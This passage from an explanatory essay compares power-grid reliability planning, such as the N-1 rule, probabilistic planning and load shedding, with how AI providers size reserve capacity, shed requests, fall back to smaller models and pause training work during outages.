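Suppose a provider runs two regions, both full at busy times, and a third would cost $40 million a year. Four times a year, the provider loses a region for two hours, and half of all requests fail. One of the four failures has a cause that would disable the third region too, so s is three-quarters. Each hour of failure costs the provider $2 million in refunds and lost business, and its customers another $6 million. These numbers are invented.

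| Losses included | Loss per hour | Annual loss prevented | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's | $2 million | $12 million | No |
| The provider's and its customers' | $8 million | $48 million | Yes |

The provider would not build the region, even though it and its customers together would be better off if it did. On the grid, a binding standard with guaranteed cost recovery solves this problem. An AI provider could solve it by charging more for a service with a reserve, as long as customers can check that the reserve exists.

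The answer also depends on why regions fail. If three of the four failures had a shared cause, the third region would prevent only $16 million of losses a year, and slower, staged rollouts would probably be a better use of the money.

Customers with a lot to lose can pay for a second provider, but this reserve may not be available when the first provider fails. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of one another, while Google's Gemini reported none. Notebookcheck found no documented common cause and pointed out that outsiders can rarely tell which infrastructure two providers share.

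### The grid's own dispute

Some power engineers doubt that the N-1 rule is worth its cost even on the grid, since it ignores how likely each failure is. In the three-line example, staying within the N-1 limit costs the city an extra $12,000 an hour. Suppose that without this precaution any line failure would black out the city's 1,800 MW for six hours, at a cost of $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The blackout would cost $108 million, so the precaution pays only if the chance of a line failure in a given hour is above

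12,000 / 108,000,000 = 1 in 9,000

which is about one failure a year. If the three lines together fail once in five years, the precaution costs almost five times what it saves. During a storm that raises the chance to 1 in 500 an hour, it saves 18 times its cost. The N-1 rule sets the same limit in both cases.

Probabilistic planning takes these differences into account. It chooses the plan x that minimizes

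K(x) + V × Σ pₖ Eₖ(x)

where K is the annual cost of building and running the grid, pₖ is the expected number of times a year that event k happens, Eₖ is the energy customers then go without, and V is the value they place on each unit of it. The events can include double failures, so a likely loss of two lines can count for more than a very unlikely loss of one.

The method needs numbers that nobody knows well. If the lines in the example failed twice a year instead of once every five years, the right decision would change. People also disagree about V, because a blackout harms a hospital far more than a household. The N-1 rule is cruder, but a regulator can check compliance without knowing the failure rate or settling on a value for V.

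The N-1 rule can also provide too little protection. In the *Power Distribution Planning Reference Book* (2004), Willis considers the rule generally sufficient where peak load is below about 70% of capacity. He warns that at substantially higher ratios, even preparing for two or three losses may not be enough, and planners need to consider probabilities. A large AI service that saves money by running many replicas close to the N-1 limit has the same problem, because one spare protects a large group less well than a small group.

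### Margin that demand uses up

Even a sufficient reserve may not last. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) argues that rising demand and pressure to use the grid fully gradually reduce its margins. Blackouts become more likely, and engineers respond to them by strengthening the grid. Demand then grows to use the new capacity. In this account, the grid keeps returning to a critical point, a level of loading at which a small failure can grow into a blackout of almost any size.

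The evidence includes blackout records from several countries, in which the frequency of blackouts seems to fall with size according to a power law. That would make very large blackouts much more common than if failures were independent. A simplified grid model with growing demand and repeated upgrades also moved toward a critical point. Other processes can produce power laws, so the records alone don't establish the cause.

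Preventing small blackouts could therefore eventually make large ones more likely, if the small ones had been prompting engineers to add capacity. Added capacity lets the grid carry more power for more people, but it doesn't make the grid more reliable in the long run.

AI demand can use up a margin much faster. At the growth rate OpenAI reported for its main database, an extra 20% of capacity would last about four weeks. A provider that wants to keep its headroom must be willing to turn customers away when new machines arrive late.

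### Acting fast instead of holding back

Grid operators can replace some headroom with remedial action schemes. These automatic systems detect a particular failure and carry out a prearranged response, such as disconnecting a generator, within a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

With such a scheme, the city in the three-line example could import all 1,800 MW. If line B failed, line A would have to carry 1,286 MW, more than its 15-minute rating of 1,200. The scheme would immediately disconnect 120 MW of demand from factories that had agreed to this in return for cheaper power. That would reduce the load on A to 1,200 MW. Fast local generators would then replace another 280 MW of imports within 15 minutes, bringing A down to its normal rating. The city would save most of the $12,000 an hour, less the discount for the factories and the cost of keeping the generators ready.

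NERC's planning standard limits cuts to customers who have not agreed to interruption, so contracts like these matter. The scheme itself can also fail, either by not acting when B fails or by disconnecting the factories on an ordinary day. Even a scheme that works as designed can do harm in a situation its designers did not foresee, as automatic load shedding did in Spain.

### Choosing which requests wait

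An AI provider can shed load more selectively than a grid operator because every request includes information about who sent it. Google's services label each request with one of four levels of importance and reject the least important first when overloaded.

Suppose in the two-region example, 30% of requests are batch jobs with a day to finish and 20% come from free users. When a region fails, the provider can postpone the batch jobs and turn the free users away. The remaining region can then serve every paying customer who is waiting for an answer, without the $40 million reserve. The provider has to do this within seconds and use little compute on each refusal, since retries could otherwise overload the remaining region.

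Providers' incident titles show the effects of limited capacity but rarely the policy behind them. IsDown (2026), a site that collects outage notices, lists two OpenAI incidents in June 2026. One disrupted service for users of the free plan and the low-priced Go plan, and the other gave Codex users an error that the selected model was "at Capacity." Neither title shows whether OpenAI chose which customers to refuse.

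Limits at peak hours keep demand down before anything fails. A provider with a peak of 1,000 requests per second and three equal regions needs 1,500 requests per second of capacity to survive the loss of one region. If limits and discounts move 200 requests per second to the night, it needs only 1,200. Customers have to rearrange their work to make this possible, and those who can't may leave.

Postponing batch work can also reduce strain on the power grid. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) simulated huge data centers at two points on a grid that had to meet the N-1 rule. In the hour with the tightest limit, postponing batch work reduced demand from 3,976 to 3,193 MW at one site and from 4,710 to 3,978 MW at the other. The grid could therefore accept a larger data center without supplying more power in that hour.

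The data center ran the postponed work from midnight to 2 a.m., using more power than it would have without the postponement. Postponing batch work can therefore cover a brief shortage but not a long one, because the jobs have deadlines.

### When a weaker answer is worse than none

A provider can also send requests to a smaller model that needs less computing power. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) studied this as a way to cut electricity use when a grid operator asks. Over a week, routing suitable queries to a pool of small models could cut power use by an average of 0.6 MW, but only by 0.49 MW in the busy evening hours. The possible savings also shrank when fewer GPUs were available, because the small models had less room for extra queries. The fallback therefore needs its own headroom, which may be smallest when the main model is busiest.

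A small model may at least keep working during a fault that disables the larger ones. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now* reported that Haiku, Anthropic's small model, seemed unaffected on September 3.

Whether its answer is better than a refusal depends mainly on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the fallback is right, v the value of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one, and d the cost of being refused and having to wait. The fallback is worth using if

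pv − (1 − p)c > −d

which means that p must be above (c − d) / (v + c). If a right answer is worth $1 and waiting costs 20 cents, the fallback needs at least this accuracy:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Lowest useful accuracy |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20% |
| $2 | 60% |
| $20 | 94% |
| $200 | 99.4% |

Someone asking for birthday party ideas can ignore a bad one, so almost any fallback will do. An agent that changes a company's payroll records should usually stop instead, because a wrong payment may go unnoticed for weeks, while a paused job is visible and can resume later.

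Telling users about the change reduces the harm from mistakes, because they can check the answers more carefully or wait. A user report on StatusGator, another outage tracker, quotes a Claude notice saying that a model was unavailable and that the user could "switch to another model." This lets the user, who knows how much harm a mistake would do, decide. If the provider switched models without notice, customers would get the same silent degradation that a bug causes. Programs that call a model need an equivalent, such as an error code or a setting that permits a fallback only for certain tasks.

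### Filling the reserve with work that can stop

A reserve costs less if it does useful work until a failure. The 2021 Microsoft paper *Flex* describes a way to do this for data-center power. In a common design, four power supply units share the load, and each runs at no more than 75% of its capacity so that any three can carry the full load.

Flex lets the company fill all four units, which makes room for a third more servers. If one unit fails, the other three have to carry 133% of their rating, which they can tolerate for only about ten seconds. In that time, software has to reduce the load. It can shut down servers whose work has copies in other data centers and slow down some others, while the most critical work continues. Another program decides in advance where to place each kind of work, so that the software can reduce the load enough on every unit.

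The paper reports that Flex left less than 5% of power capacity unusable and allowed up to 33% more servers. It estimates that this saves hundreds of millions of dollars in construction costs per site. Flex still relies on a reserve, but part of it is now in other data centers that hold copies of the interrupted work. If those sites use Flex too, a failure that affects several of them could leave the copies without enough power.

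AI companies can pause a lot of their work. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data-center power, estimates that interrupting jobs such as pre-training loses less than a tenth as much value as interrupting on-demand work under a service contract. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model, and engineers regularly save its progress so it can resume after a stop.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which less than a third went to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If a company used 30% of its machines to serve customers and 60% for research, pausing a sixth of the research would free enough machines to raise serving capacity by a third.

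This could change the decision about the third region. If training jobs worth $30 million a year ran there between failures, the reserve's net cost would be $10 million, less than the $12 million it saves the provider. The machines would have to be suitable for serving, unlike some of the servers OpenAI borrowed during its February 10 shortage. They would need the right model ready to load and enough network capacity to reach users. Someone would also need the authority to stop a training run during an outage, even if the company was racing to finish a new model.
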